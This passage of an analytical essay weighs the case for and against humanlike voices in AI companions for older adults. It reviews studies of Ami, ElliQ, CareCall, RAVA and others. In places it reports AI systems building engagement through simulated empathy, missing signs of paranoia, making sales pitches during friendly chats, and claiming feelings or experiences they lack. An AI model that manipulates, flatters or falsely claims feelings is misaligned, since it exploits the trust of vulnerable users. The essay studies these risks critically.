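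One carer thought that a bedtime story or a passage of scripture in the carer's own voice might help someone fall asleep. Another idea was to have a synthetic Harrison Ford tell older people that it was all right to wear adult nappies. The bedtime reading offers comfort from someone the listener knows, whereas the Ford message uses a film star to get compliance and has him vouch for something he never said. A carer who was also an older adult thought the celebrity message unnecessary, because by that age "a diaper is a diaper".

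The three older adults were both drawn to artificial company and uneasy about it. One suggested that a system could learn to support depressed people the way "AI girlfriends" learn what their users want. Another asked whether AI could really meet anyone's emotional needs, and said it "scares me when they pretend, they're human or sound human". A participant who had told an Amazon Echo "I love you", as an experiment, heard a human-sounding voice reply and wondered, "Was it mocking?" The humanlike voice made this user suspicious without deceiving them, an effect the deception argument does not predict.

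Nine participants are too few to show how common any of these reactions are. They also had to be using voice assistants already or be interested in them, so the study probably missed people who dislike the whole idea.

Sparrow and Sparrow proposed a more demanding consultation, in which organisers would gather a representative sample of older people, let them question both roboticists and critics, and ask whether they wanted the machines. The organisers would have to offer real alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits from a person. The Sparrows expected participants to reject most of the proposed uses, but thought the answer should depend on what informed older people decide. Their position is therefore more compatible with the argument from choice than their language about delusion suggests.

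### What happens to human care

Even a completely honest machine could do harm if people stopped visiting because of it. Sparrow and Sparrow begin this argument by observing that the people who wash, dress and feed a frail person in aged care, or clean her room, may be the only ones she regularly talks to. They cite an Australian figure that older people living alone spend more than 79% of their waking time by themselves.

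When the Sparrows were writing, staff accounted for 75% to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. A manager who buys a labour-saving machine can either keep the same staff and give each resident more attention, or employ fewer people. The Sparrows suspected that managers would cut staff, whatever the designers had intended.

They were less sure that robots would save much money, because care workers are paid so little that a machine would have to be very cheap to compete. That doubt mostly doesn't apply to voice agents, because a telephone call from a language model costs far less than a physical robot. But a voice agent can't wash anyone or mop a floor, so it can most easily take over conversation, such as the welfare call, the chat after lunch or the Sunday call from a son. The Sparrows worried that cleaning robots would remove the company that comes with the cleaning, and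 that worry applies more directly to voice agents.

Families, as well as managers, can cut back on human company. In *Granny and the robots*, imagined relatives reassure each other: "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to." The Petrie-Flom Center (2019) recounts that a man called Tim told Turkle that Paro made it much easier to "walk out that door" after seeing his mother in her nursing home. Turkle asks whether this relief deceives people into thinking that they need to visit less. In this case, Tim would be the one with the false belief, and telling his mother that Paro is a machine would not correct it.

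Less human contact might harm health. *Granny and the robots* cites a study that followed 823 older people in Chicago for up to five years, in which the lonelier participants were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This link is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that loneliness caused the disease, since people in its early stages may withdraw from others.

There is little evidence for the prediction. Tim is one man, and he said that leaving had become easier, not that he visited less often. None of these writers reports how many visits people received before and after a machine arrived. Some small studies suggest that a robot can increase human contact. *Granny and the robots* describes a care home where residents talked to one another more and bickered less once they had Paro, a robotic seal. But those residents could pass Paro around, while an agent that listens to one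 person in a private room gives her neighbours nothing to share.

The argument can also make human care sound better than it is. Sparrow and Sparrow plausibly say that a person who grants a wish offers a recognition that no machine can, but human carers do not always offer it. *Granny and the robots* quotes a woman who found her husband close to tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A nurse told her not to worry, as they would have changed the sheets. A machine under his own control could have spared him this.

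### A human visitor, or nobody?

Defenders of voice companions usually compare them with having no company. In *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy* (2018), Turkle concedes that robots may be better than nothing but thinks they will never be enough. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that this comparison misrepresents the choice, because a society can also spend more on human care.

Researchers can build the same mistake into an experiment. In *Granny and the robots*, the Sharkeys object that studies of robotic pets often compared residents who had a robot with residents who had nothing. Even someone in solitary confinement might benefit from a robot, so they would rather see the comparison group receive individual attention, such as a visitor who sits and chats while holding the resident's hand. They also want longer studies. The director of one Japanese care home said that residents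 liked ifbot, a talking robot designed for older people, for about a month and then lost interest. A short trial would have made ifbot look successful. Ifbot worked from stored patterns of conversation, so a present-day agent may hold residents' interest for longer.

In her interview with Laine Perfas, Turkle blames the shortage of human care on "a lack of imagination and political will". She says that governments have defunded therapy and social work, and that the technology industry offers chatbots for the loneliness it helped to cause. She expects staff shortages to continue if money goes to data centres instead.

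Turkle's answer is addressed to governments, but a widow who is alone this evening does not control a government's budget, and her alternative to the agent may be the television. A city deciding whether to buy ten thousand subscriptions could hire callers instead. One can therefore consistently think that she should have the agent and that the city should not use it to save on staff. But her purchase may make it easier for the city to choose subscriptions over callers, since residents who already have something to talk to are less likely to demand a caller.

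*Granny and the robots* suggests protections, including limits on how long anyone may be left with only a robot for company. A companion might also track how much human contact its owner has and alert carers when there is too little. It would have to record who comes and goes, which some owners would dislike more than being alone.

The workshop participants told Singh and Martin-Hammond that technology should not replace human kindness, but one carer wanted to use it to protect her relationship with her mother. As her mother's health declined, their mornings had turned into a list of requests. She wanted her mother to leave the list with a voice assistant, so that the two of them could begin the day with "Hello, good morning. I love you," and she could check the message afterwards. The daughter would still provide the affection, so the assistant would need to understand the mother's speech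 but would not need to seem fond of her.

### Companies that profit from attachment

The commercial objection is that companies can profit from a user's attachment to a voice agent. People find it hard to give up something they are attached to, and a company earns money when they keep using its product. If a warmer voice or a more personal question increases attachment, the company has a reason to add it, whether or not it helps the user. This objection applies even if the user has no false beliefs about the agent and still sees her family every week.

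Turkle thinks companies already design chatbots to keep users happily engaged, and use simulated empathy to do it (Harvard Gazette, *lifting a few with my chatbot*, 2024). In passages Cooperman quotes from her new book, she says the chatbots "optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm". For instance, they missed signs of paranoia and disordered thinking because they were built to be supportive. Turkle collected these cases, so they can't show how often such harm occurs, and they are not specifically about older people or speech.

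Companies can charge for artificial companionship. The GiveCare wiki's *Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?*, a summary of a 2024 essay by Turkle, reports that the companion app Replika has two million users, 250,000 of whom pay. Those figures show that there is a market, but not that anyone in it is being exploited, since people also pay for novels and piano lessons because they enjoy them.

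What a company gains from users' attachment depends on how it is paid. If it sells advertising or goods, it benefits from longer conversations and from whatever users reveal in them. If it charges a flat monthly fee, it may prefer customers to talk less, since every conversation uses computing power, but it does not want them to cancel. If a local authority pays, the company has to satisfy officials, who may care more about the cost per resident than about whether residents enjoy the calls.

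Attachment could also help a company to sell other things. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a 2011 warning from the roboticist Matthias Scheutz that a company could exploit people's one-sided bonds with robots to encourage them to buy its products. They add that an older person who regards a robot as a friend might tell it things she would not want shared, or follow its bad advice. Scheutz was describing a risk, and the Sharkeys' accompanying evidence of long-term bonding comes from toddlers in a day-care centre. But it is easy to imagine a company doing this with a voice agent that remembers a user's worries and starts conversations. Intuition Robotics hopes ElliQ's empathy will build trust, which may encourage healthier habits but would also help to sell products such as funeral plans.

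One older adult in the workshops had already received a sales offer during a friendly exchange with an Echo. The participant asked what it could do and chose the quiz game *Jeopardy!* The music started, and it seemed a good thing for people who can't get about. Then the Echo offered a free week's trial, after which the game would cost $7.95 a month. The Echo stated the price, so this was not deception, and nothing suggests that the participant was attached to the device. Still, the participant had not realised that anything on it would cost extra.

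A software company can change overnight how its agent talks to every customer, and can test which version leads to the fewest cancellations. People often become attached to human workers who are paid to serve them too, and a popular hairdresser earns more than a rude one. But a hairdresser usually sees only a few people a day, and can decide not to sell an expensive treatment to a customer who is confused. Intuition Robotics' code of ethics offers some reassurance, but it is voluntary, and the company's income still depends on people keeping ElliQ.

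The commercial objection supports rules about selling and cancelling more directly than a ban on humanlike voices, because a flat-voiced agent could also interrupt users with special offers. A humanlike voice adds to the problem to the extent that it makes older users more trusting or more dependent.

Rules on cancelling would help some users more than others. The older adults in the workshops worried that they would become less careful about subscriptions as they aged. Participants also recognised that someone who relied on an assistant for care might have to choose between paying for it and losing the help. A woman of 85 who has come to talk to the agent every morning may understand the bill and still feel unable to stop paying it.

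## The case for an agent that is sociable but plainly a machine

Supporters of the third position accept that an older person may want an agent that listens, remembers and answers kindly, but they don't think it has to imitate a person to do so. They would keep sociability high and human-likeness low. The two don't always go together. A dog is good company without seeming human, while a call-centre worker reading from a script is human but barely sociable.

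Some of the best-known supporters of this approach work for AI companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants AI "that only ever presents itself as an AI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He still wants it to be a "helpful companion", according to TechRadar's *AI that seems conscious is coming*. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's then head of model behaviour calls the aim "warmth without selfhood". Both were worried about users of any age who come to think a chatbot is conscious. Design researchers had reached a similar conclusion years earlier because people kept giving up on their voice assistants.

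### A voice that promises too much

Roger Moore, a speech scientist at Sheffield, cites a survey in which 13% of respondents used an assistant such as Siri every day, while 46% had tried one once and stopped. In *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?*, Moore (2016) blames a "habitability gap". A system that accepts a few fixed commands is easy to use because people know what to say. Accepting more kinds of speech makes it easier still, until users can no longer tell what it will understand, and then it becomes much harder to use. A natural human voice adds to the confusion by suggesting that the system understands as well as a person does. Moore quotes the designer Bruce Balentine, who wrote that "It's better to be a good machine than a bad person", and recommends matching the whole design to its weakest component.

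In *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces*, Moore (2019) proposes rules for matching a voice to its device. The device's size should determine how large the voice sounds, its material should determine the timbre, and its level of understanding should determine how complex its sentences are. A small plastic device would therefore have a small, slightly plastic voice.

*Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (2019) notes that people adjust their expectations of a system with experience and already regard machines as more basic conversation partners. Moore replies that this adjustment takes sustained use, and people may not try a system again after a bad first encounter.

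Moore was writing before language models could hold a conversation, and he was wrong to suspect that a general-purpose talking agent might be as impossible as faster-than-light travel. His rule about the weakest component is still useful, although the weakest component has changed. An agent can now discuss almost anything with a woman of 80, but it can still mishear her, interrupt her or be unable to ring the chemist. CareCall's users ran into this kind of mismatch when they asked it to get their refrigerators repaired. The rule also allows a more human voice as the rest of the system improves, so it is not a permanent objection to humanlike voices.

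In *Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach*, Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022) would keep the natural voice and have the agent signal when it is unsure, as people do with "um", hesitations and words like "might". They cite experiments in which listeners heard uncertainty in synthetic voices that used such signals, and found the voices no less natural. An agent that is plainly a machine could do part of this by saying, "I may have misheard the name of that tablet." But Becker and colleagues also want agents to express embarrassment, which would mean claiming a feeling.

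### Changing the role with the task

Companies usually give a voice agent one human character for every task. Google's designers imagined its Assistant as a young woman from Colorado who had won $100,000 on a children's edition of *Jeopardy!* and whose parents were a research librarian and a physics professor. Critics say that this approach raises expectations the system can't meet, and that a deferential female assistant reinforces the old idea that women should serve others. A single character also suits some tasks badly, since people want different things from an agent when they're setting a timer and when they're chatting.

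In *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces*, Desai, Dubiel and Leiva (2024) compared human and non-human roles for a voice agent. They played recorded conversations to 240 American adults with a mean age of 43, all regular users of voice agents. The same synthetic voice gave health advice in the manner of a doctor or an encyclopedia, and financial advice in the manner of an adviser or a calculator. Listeners enjoyed the doctor slightly more than the encyclopedia, at 5.43 against 5.32 out of 7, but enjoyment did not differ significantly between the adviser and the calculator. Across both subjects, trust was 5.62 for the human roles and 5.58 for the non-human ones. Removing the human role therefore made little difference to enjoyment or trust, even though the researchers had written the non-human versions to be more direct and less conversational.

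Desai, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces*, propose changing an agent's role to suit the task. They asked 130 American adults, with a mean age of 38, to rate 20 roles for formality and dominance, and then how formal and dominant an agent should be in 20 situations. They matched each type of situation to the role with the closest ratings, but did not ask whether people would like an agent to play that role, such as a genie reading out the weather.

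| Task | Closest role | Reply in that role | Reply from the standard assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command (the weather) | Genie | "What am I seeing then? Hmm, there we go." | "It's 66 and sunny." |
| Social talk (a joke) | Admirer | "You know, you have the best taste in humor." | Tells the joke at once |
| Information (a football score) | The computer in *Star Trek* | "Accessing current sports data." | "Here's information from CBS Sports." |
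| Recovering from an error (an ambiguous name) | Search engine | Answers about the whisky, then asks if the user meant the fighter | Answers about the whisky only |

Another 91 American adults, with a mean age of 41, heard recordings of both versions in the same synthetic voice. They rated the changing version more enjoyable (5.29 against 4.79 out of 7) and were somewhat more inclined to adopt it (4.40 against 4.02). Ratings of trust and intelligence did not differ significantly. The changing version also had longer and livelier lines, so the new roles may not have caused the higher ratings.

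Three of the four roles were not human, yet some listeners thought the changing version sounded more like a person. One said it "felt more human and less stiff", and another complained that it was "trying too hard to be human". The agent in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) changed its personality with the context, and participants often treated it as a human partner too. Giving an agent a non-human role evidently doesn't make it plainly a machine if its lines have enough character.

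Role changes could also confuse someone with dementia, who might take the genie and the computer for two visitors. A simpler design would keep one voice and vary only how much the agent says, using a few words to set a timer and more to chat about the garden.

### What such an agent would say

Supporters disagree about which humanlike cues to remove. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* accepts "think" and "remember" because familiar words help less technical people. It also accepts ChatGPT saying "I'm doing well" when someone asks how it is, since constant reminders that it has no feelings become tiresome. The essay rules out giving ChatGPT an invented past, romantic interests or a fear of death. Suleyman is stricter and has urged developers to remove phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", according to IBM.

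In Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that every talking AI keep its wording but pass its voice through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their buzzing voices. They suggest a frequency of 30 to 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20%. They say this leaves speech intelligible, but they offer sample clips, not tests with older listeners. Someone with hearing loss may find a buzzing voice harder to follow.

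An agent can show interest in the user without claiming to have feelings. CareCall told the man that it wanted to learn to draw. A plainly artificial agent could instead ask what he was drawing and, the following week, how the picture had turned out. He might miss hearing that the agent wanted to learn, but he could still talk about his own drawing.

In the invented exchange below, Margaret, who is 80, has not recorded taking her morning blood pressure tablet. When the agent mentions it, she says she slept badly and forgot. The first two rows come before her answer and the next three after it.

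| Cue that differs | Humanlike version | Plainly artificial version |
|---|---|---|
| Name and persona | "Morning, Margaret, it's Anna!" | "Good morning, Margaret. This is your home assistant." |
| Claimed feeling | "I was getting worried. Have you had your tablet?" | "Your eight o'clock tablet isn't marked as taken. Have you had it?" |
| Claimed experience | "Oh, I know what those nights are like." | "A bad night can throw the whole morning out." |
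| How it refers to memory | "I've been thinking about how tired you were on Tuesday." | "My notes say you slept badly on Tuesday too. Is something keeping you awake?" |
| Appeal to the relationship | "Let's check the leaflet about late tablets. Do it for me?" | "The leaflet covers late tablets. Shall I read it out, or ring the pharmacist?" |
| Sound of the voice | Natural, with a sigh | Clear and unhurried, with a slight electronic tone |

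Both versions greet Margaret by name, notice the tablet, remember Tuesday and offer help. The artificial version still uses "I" for things it can do, such as reading aloud, but not for feelings or experiences. A stricter designer would remove "I" altogether. The humanlike version asks Margaret to look after herself as a favour to a machine, which might work but could leave her feeling that she had let Anna down.

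### Can an agent be warm without seeming human?

The main objection is that warmth itself makes an agent seem human. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a language model's warmth and competence, each at three levels. Compared with the lowest level of warmth, the middle level increased perceived human-likeness by 0.31 standard deviations and the highest by 0.40, but the difference between those two levels was not significant. Competence had no significant effect.

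Empathy had a similar effect, whether the model appeared to share a feeling or only to understand it. This is a problem for the third position, because an agent can hardly listen well without appearing to understand.

Some researchers count warmth as a humanlike feature. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment that separately varied two sets of features meant to make a chatbot more humanlike. One was "conversational sociability", which included warmth and emotional language, and the other included response speed, text length and emojis. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, told IBM that language, memory and empathy are each useful, but that "when they come together, they create a seemingly conscious AI."

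Designers can, however, make an agent seem more artificial. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats artificiality as part of an agent's personality, and reports that changing the design accounted for about 19% of the variation in how artificial the agent seemed (partial eta squared 0.19). Participants' tendency to anthropomorphise made no significant difference, although few of them had a strong tendency to do so. The experiment varied artificiality and Machiavellianism but not warmth, so it doesn't show how artificial a very warm agent can seem.

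Complete separation therefore looks unlikely, but the third position doesn't require it. A warm agent can score higher on human-likeness without anyone believing that it worries about them. For instance, CareCall's users were more grateful to the version with a memory but hardly more likely to treat it as a person.

Attachment is a harder problem. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* concedes that even users who are certain AI isn't conscious "can form deep emotional attachments", so making the agent plainly a machine may correct a false belief without reducing the attachment. According to research cited in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), lonely people tend to anthropomorphise AI more, so the problem may be worse for them.

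Warmth can also have a drawback unrelated to seeming human. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites 2025 Oxford research in which training language models to be warmer made them less reliable. In Margaret's case, a kind answer about a late tablet is useful only if it is also correct.

### A counsellor with two faces, and chatbots with names

Two experiments published in 2026 varied how human an agent looked but kept its conversation the same. Neither used a voice, and most participants were young.

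In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 Korean students, with a mean age of 23.1, one session with Cure, a scripted text counsellor that they answered by pressing buttons. Half saw a photograph of a woman and half saw a faceless robotic device. The students who saw the device rated the counsellor as more authentic, at 3.86 out of 7 against 3.40, but the effect was small (partial eta squared = 0.03).

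Oddly, they also rated the machine-like counsellor as more humanlike, at 3.54 against 3.09 (partial eta squared 0.04). The scale measured how natural and lifelike Cure seemed, and a stock photograph attached to scripted text may have looked fake. The result is therefore poor evidence that people prefer a machine-like agent.

Jang and colleagues also varied whether Cure stated facts about students' difficulties, described students it had counselled, or claimed to have suffered in the same way.

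| Rating out of 7 | Facts only | Other students' experiences | Its own suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity, machine-like | 3.89 | 4.24 | 3.45 |
| Authenticity, human-like | 2.88 | 3.47 | 3.86 |
| Intimacy, machine-like | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Intimacy, human-like | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

The machine-like counsellor lost its advantage in authenticity when it claimed to have suffered, which fits the advice that a machine should not pretend to have feelings. But the best-scoring version also misled students, because it spoke as if it had counselled people when it was a scripted prototype that had never counselled anyone. Students felt less close to the counsellor when it stuck to facts. The researchers excluded 21 people from the best-scoring group after a burst of responses that differed from the rest of the sample, so the group's higher scores need to be replicated.

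Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, recruited 180 adults aged 18 to 82, but their mean age was only 28.7 and most were psychology students. Participants read five chats, each with two versions of the chatbot. One version had a popular name and a cartoon woman, and the other had a neutral name and a schematic picture. Participants were slightly more willing to use the humanlike versions (partial eta squared 0.04), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for age and gender.

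The names and pictures did not significantly change how human the chatbots seemed (3.62 against 3.56 out of 7). A company could probably drop them without losing many users, but doing so would not make the agent much more plainly a machine. The conversation mattered more, and participants were most willing to use the chatbot that had helped someone look after a house plant, whichever name and picture it had.

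## What older users say they want

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built Ami Chat, a talking chatbot for older people. It runs on a language model, has large buttons, and appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman who answers in short, colloquial phrases. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'* describes a study in which 140 people aged 60 to 89, all living outside institutions, used it for one session and then answered questions about whether they would use a social chatbot in daily life.

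The researchers began with factors that often predict whether older people take up a new technology, such as how easy they find it and how healthy they feel. These explained 26% of the variation in participants' intention to use the chatbot, Ami. The researchers then added three ratings of Ami: how human it seemed, how genuine and responsive it felt, and how much talking to it felt like talking with a friend. These explained a further 27%.

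Participants were most inclined to use Ami if they felt confident and supported in operating it, found it authentic, and felt that the conversation was close and two-way. But among people who felt equally close to Ami, those who found it more humanlike were less inclined to use it. Yow Wei Quin, the psychologist who led the study, concluded that people may not want "chatbots that pretend to be people".

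Older users seem to support an agent that is sociable but plainly a machine. This evidence is more relevant than the experiments with Cure and the named chatbots, because the participants were older adults and the chatbot spoke.

### Why this is not a general dislike of humanlike agents

Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that people who found Ami more humanlike were less inclined to use it, but omits the condition about closeness. Without that condition, the claim is much broader and doesn't follow from the result.

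On the whole, houses with more bedrooms sell for more because they are usually bigger. Among houses with the same floor area, though, those with more bedrooms may sell for less because each room is smaller.

Ami may be a similar case. People who felt close to Ami were keener to use it, and a humanlike manner may be part of what makes a conversation feel close. If so, comparing people who felt equally close captures the drawbacks of human-likeness but not its main benefit.

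In a smaller study, *Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), 32 people aged 66 to 85 talked to Ami for about 20 minutes. Each one-unit rise in their rating of the interaction's quality predicted a rise of 1.30 in intention to use Ami, while each one-unit rise in their rating of its human-likeness predicted a fall of 0.65, when the other ratings stayed the same.

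Suppose that these coefficients are standardised, so that a unit is one standard deviation, and that the model contained only these two ratings. Call the correlation between the two ratings *r*. The simple correlation between human-likeness and intention, with nothing held constant, is then:

−0.65 + 1.30*r*

Rating Ami one standard deviation more humanlike directly lowers a person's intention to use it by 0.65 standard deviations. But people who rate Ami that much more humanlike also tend to rate the interaction *r* standard deviations better, which raises intention by 1.30*r*. The two effects cancel out when *r* is 0.5. Above that, people who find Ami more humanlike are on the whole keener to use it. At *r* = 0.7, for example, the simple correlation between humanlikeness and intention is 0.26.

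The coefficients are evidence that *r* is above 0.5. Under the same assumptions, the two ratings together explain a share of the variation in intention equal to 1.30² + 0.65² − (2 × 1.30 × 0.65 × *r*), or about 2.11 − 1.69*r*. This share can't exceed 1, so *r* must be at least 0.66 and the simple correlation at least 0.21.

The real model may have included other ratings, which would change these figures, and 32 people are too few to estimate the coefficients precisely. The calculation shows that a coefficient can be negative even when people generally like humanlike agents, but not that the 140 people in the larger study liked them.

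There are two further reasons for caution. First, the researchers measured closeness by asking how much the exchange resembled a conversation with a friend. Since friends are usually human, anyone who gave a high score had already likened Ami to a person in one respect. Second, every participant met the same Ami, with the same face, persona and local turns of phrase. Because nobody tried a plainer version, the study can't show that anyone would have preferred one.

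Other results from the smaller study fit the third position better. Participants rated the interaction more highly if they found Ami sociable and empathetic, and less highly if they thought it had agency, or acted of its own accord. This suggests they wanted Ami to listen well without seeming to have a will of its own. Sou and colleagues conclude only that "overly human-like AI may not always appeal to older users".

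### Saudi chatbot users and American volunteers

Perceived humanness had the opposite relationship with intention in Saudi Arabia. Al-Somali (2025), in *Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare*, surveyed 158 people aged 60 and over about healthcare chatbots. Satisfied respondents tended to see the chatbots as more human, and those who saw them as more human tended to say they would keep using them. Al-Somali treats perceived humanness as a step between satisfaction and the intention to continue.

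The survey collected all its answers at one time, so it can't establish that order. People who already meant to keep using a chatbot may have described it more generously. The difference from Singapore also doesn't show that Saudis like humanlike agents more than Singaporeans do. Al-Somali's model didn't include closeness of interaction, so the two studies tested different things statistically. A healthcare chatbot is also a different product from a companion, and people may find a human manner reassuring when they ask about their medicines without wanting it in a cartoon companion.

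Human-likeness is only one influence on whether older people intend to use a device. Kniepkamp, Wortmann and Kroenung (2026), in *Understanding Older Adults' Intention to Use AI-based Devices*, surveyed 303 older adults and found that social and emotional factors affected how useful they expected such devices to be and whether they intended to use them. The factors in the analysis included enjoyment and feeling isolated.

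Americans were much less enthusiastic about companion robots when researchers described them in a survey. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 825 adults, 496 of them over 64, who had joined a panel on health and technology. The survey went out in June 2020, during the pandemic. Respondents read that robots could hold conversations and keep people company, and saw pictures of ElliQ and another companion robot, GenieConnect.

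When asked whether a talking artificial companion would make them feel less lonely if they were lonely, 25.3% of respondents said "definitely no", 43.4% said "probably no" and only 3.2% said "definitely yes". Respondents were also asked how comfortable they would be, if they had dementia, with their main carer letting them believe that an artificial companion was human. Most would be uncomfortable (43.6% very and 25.7% somewhat), while 8.8% would be very comfortable. People over 64 were less hopeful than younger respondents that a companion would make them less lonely, and less comfortable with the deception.

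These answers are evidence against the strong claims that older people are eager for artificial company and that they don't mind being fooled. But neither question was about whether a companion should have a humanlike voice or manner. A woman could object to her son telling her that ElliQ is a person and still want ElliQ to speak naturally.

Few of the respondents are also likely to have tried what they were giving opinions about. One retired technology worker, who used Google Home, said, "I'm not sure how I would feel if I actually interacted with one." The sample was about 96% white and better educated than average, and 84% were highly confident with computers, so we can learn little from it about poorer people or those who avoid technology.

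Of the 315 people who added comments, 45 raised concerns about privacy and surveillance, the most common complaint. Another 32 wrote that robots cannot or should not replace human experience, and 22 said they would rather have a person or a pet. One called artificial companions "the illusion of intimacy without actual intimacy". That complaint would apply to a very sociable machine even if it had an electronic voice and never claimed to be human.

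### Choosing a voice and a manner

To find out what people prefer, researchers have to offer them a choice or compare their reactions to different versions. *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (Chin, Desai and colleagues, 2023) did this in a simulated home with RAVA, a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. RAVA guided 34 people aged 50 to 64 and 24 people aged 65 to 80 through games and asked them questions. It spoke either formally or informally, always in the same synthetic voice.

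| Moment | Formal RAVA | Informal RAVA |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself | "Hello, this is RAVA, the voice assistant." | "Hey there, my name is RAVA." |
| Hearing the user's name | "RAVA is pleased to make your acquaintance." | "Nice, I am excited to meet you." |
| Explaining its role | "RAVA will instruct you on the order of the games." | "I will guide you on the order of the games" |
| Ending a break | "The 30 second break has concluded." | "The 30 second break is over." |

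The middle-aged group accepted both versions about equally. The older group preferred the informal one, especially those who scored low on agreeableness (how cooperative and considerate a person is). This preference counts against the strictest form of the third position, in which the agent avoids "I" altogether, as the formal version of RAVA did.

But the informal version differed in several ways at once. It said "I", claimed to be excited, and used plainer English. "The break is over" is less stiff than "the break has concluded", but no more human. A designer could keep the plain words and drop the excitement, and nothing in the experiment suggests that older users would mind.

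Older participants compared the formal version of RAVA to professionals such as librarians and teachers, and the informal version to spouses and relatives. Removing "I" and the friendly greetings seems to have changed which kind of person RAVA reminded them of, rather than making it seem like a machine. The study had only 24 older participants, so these differences need to be tested with a larger group.

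In *I am old too!*, a Turkish experiment, Rızvanoğlu and Yücel had 60 people aged 65 to 75 talk to a Google Home speaker about the Covid-19 quarantine, again with a researcher secretly choosing the replies. None of the participants had used a voice assistant before. The speaker's male voice sounded either about 20 or about 60, and it either expressed empathy or mostly just gave advice.

Most participants preferred the younger voice, although the researchers had expected them to feel closer to the older one because people tend to like those who resemble them. These participants saw technology as something for the young and thought a younger voice would know more about it. One man said the older voice "made me feel old" and wondered whether it was speaking slowly because it thought he couldn't follow. The researchers had made the older voice slower and lower in pitch, so participants may have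 disliked its pace more than its age.

Participants also responded better to empathy. Half of the 60 found the assistant's kind words amusing and helpful. Those who heard the less empathetic version called it "bossy", "distant" and "rude", although it made the same suggestions, and some suspected that it was recording them. But those who liked the empathetic version often did so because it wasn't human. It would not judge them, boast about its advice or repeat what they said, unlike the friends one woman called "blabbermouth buddies". They wanted a kind listener without the risks of confiding in a person. Some of CareCall's users had felt much the same.

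These participants could not tell from the speaker's kind manner whether it was recording them, so their confidence in its discretion had no better basis than the others' suspicion. The paper's figures also call for caution. It reports that 40 participants thought the assistant could have a "heart to heart chat" and keep it private, but an even split would have given only 30 people the empathetic version. It includes interview comments and counts but no statistical tests.

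Preferences about voices can reflect prejudices too. For *'No, not that voice again!'* (2025), Pradhan, Erete and colleagues let older adults customise the human characteristics of a voice assistant. The participants' comments revealed stereotypes about age, gender and race, and some had reasons for leaving the characteristics unchanged. The researchers warn that designers build such biases into the product, often at the expense of older people. If older users ask for a young voice because they think old people are slow or out of date, a company that provides one may reinforce that belief, but it would be overbearing to refuse.

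In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested voice assistant personalities with 140 older adults, who watched interactive storyboards about an older man, Arthur, and his assistant, Robin. Robin gave Arthur a routine reminder or an emergency alert and explained why. Each participant saw Robin with one of four personalities: high or low in agreeableness, or high or low in extraversion. Participants rated Robin more favourably when it was highly agreeable, whatever information it used to explain itself.

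Unsurprisingly, people prefer a kind assistant to an unkind one. The comparison doesn't show that they want a humanlike one, since a plainly artificial agent can also be considerate. The participants were also judging how Robin treated Arthur, and might feel differently about an assistant that reminded them to take their own tablets every morning.

### What people do with a device at home

An older user's preferences, intentions and habits can differ. A man may like one voice better than another without wanting a device that uses either. He may leave a demonstration intending to use the device and then never plug it in, or he may use one every day because his daughter installed it, while wishing it talked less. The Singapore team acknowledges that intention after one session does not prove lasting use, and plans to follow people who use the chatbot, now called Ami-Go, in everyday settings.

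For *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"* (2019), Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar put Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. All but one lived alone, and none used a computer, phone or tablet daily. The researchers interviewed them four times, checked in through a daily automated phone call, and collected logs of what they asked the device.

The same person could treat Alexa as humanlike at one moment and as an object at another. This depended partly on how well Alexa responded, how much the person wanted company, where the device stood in the house, and how long the person had been using it. A sample of seven is too small to show how common such shifts are, but they raise a problem for questionnaires like the one in Singapore. A single rating of human-likeness after 20 minutes may reflect only how the agent seemed at that moment.

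A longer study of 13 Americans living alone found that practical use came more easily than companionship. Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, installed Echo Dots and smart light bulbs in the participants' homes for eight weeks and interviewed them before and after. Their mean age was 76, 12 were women, and none had used such a device before.

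They mostly used it for alarms, reminders, the weather, music, timers and shopping lists. Eleven of the 13 worked it into their daily routines, and one said, "I am not going to go without it now." All described it primarily as a useful tool, and 12 reported no change in their sense of social connection.

On a short loneliness questionnaire, however, the group's average rose from 6.62 to 7.92 out of 9, where a higher score means less lonely. The study had no control group, and the researchers checked in with participants every week, so the Echo may not have caused the improvement. The interviews and the scores point in different directions, which is another reason not to rely on a single kind of answer.

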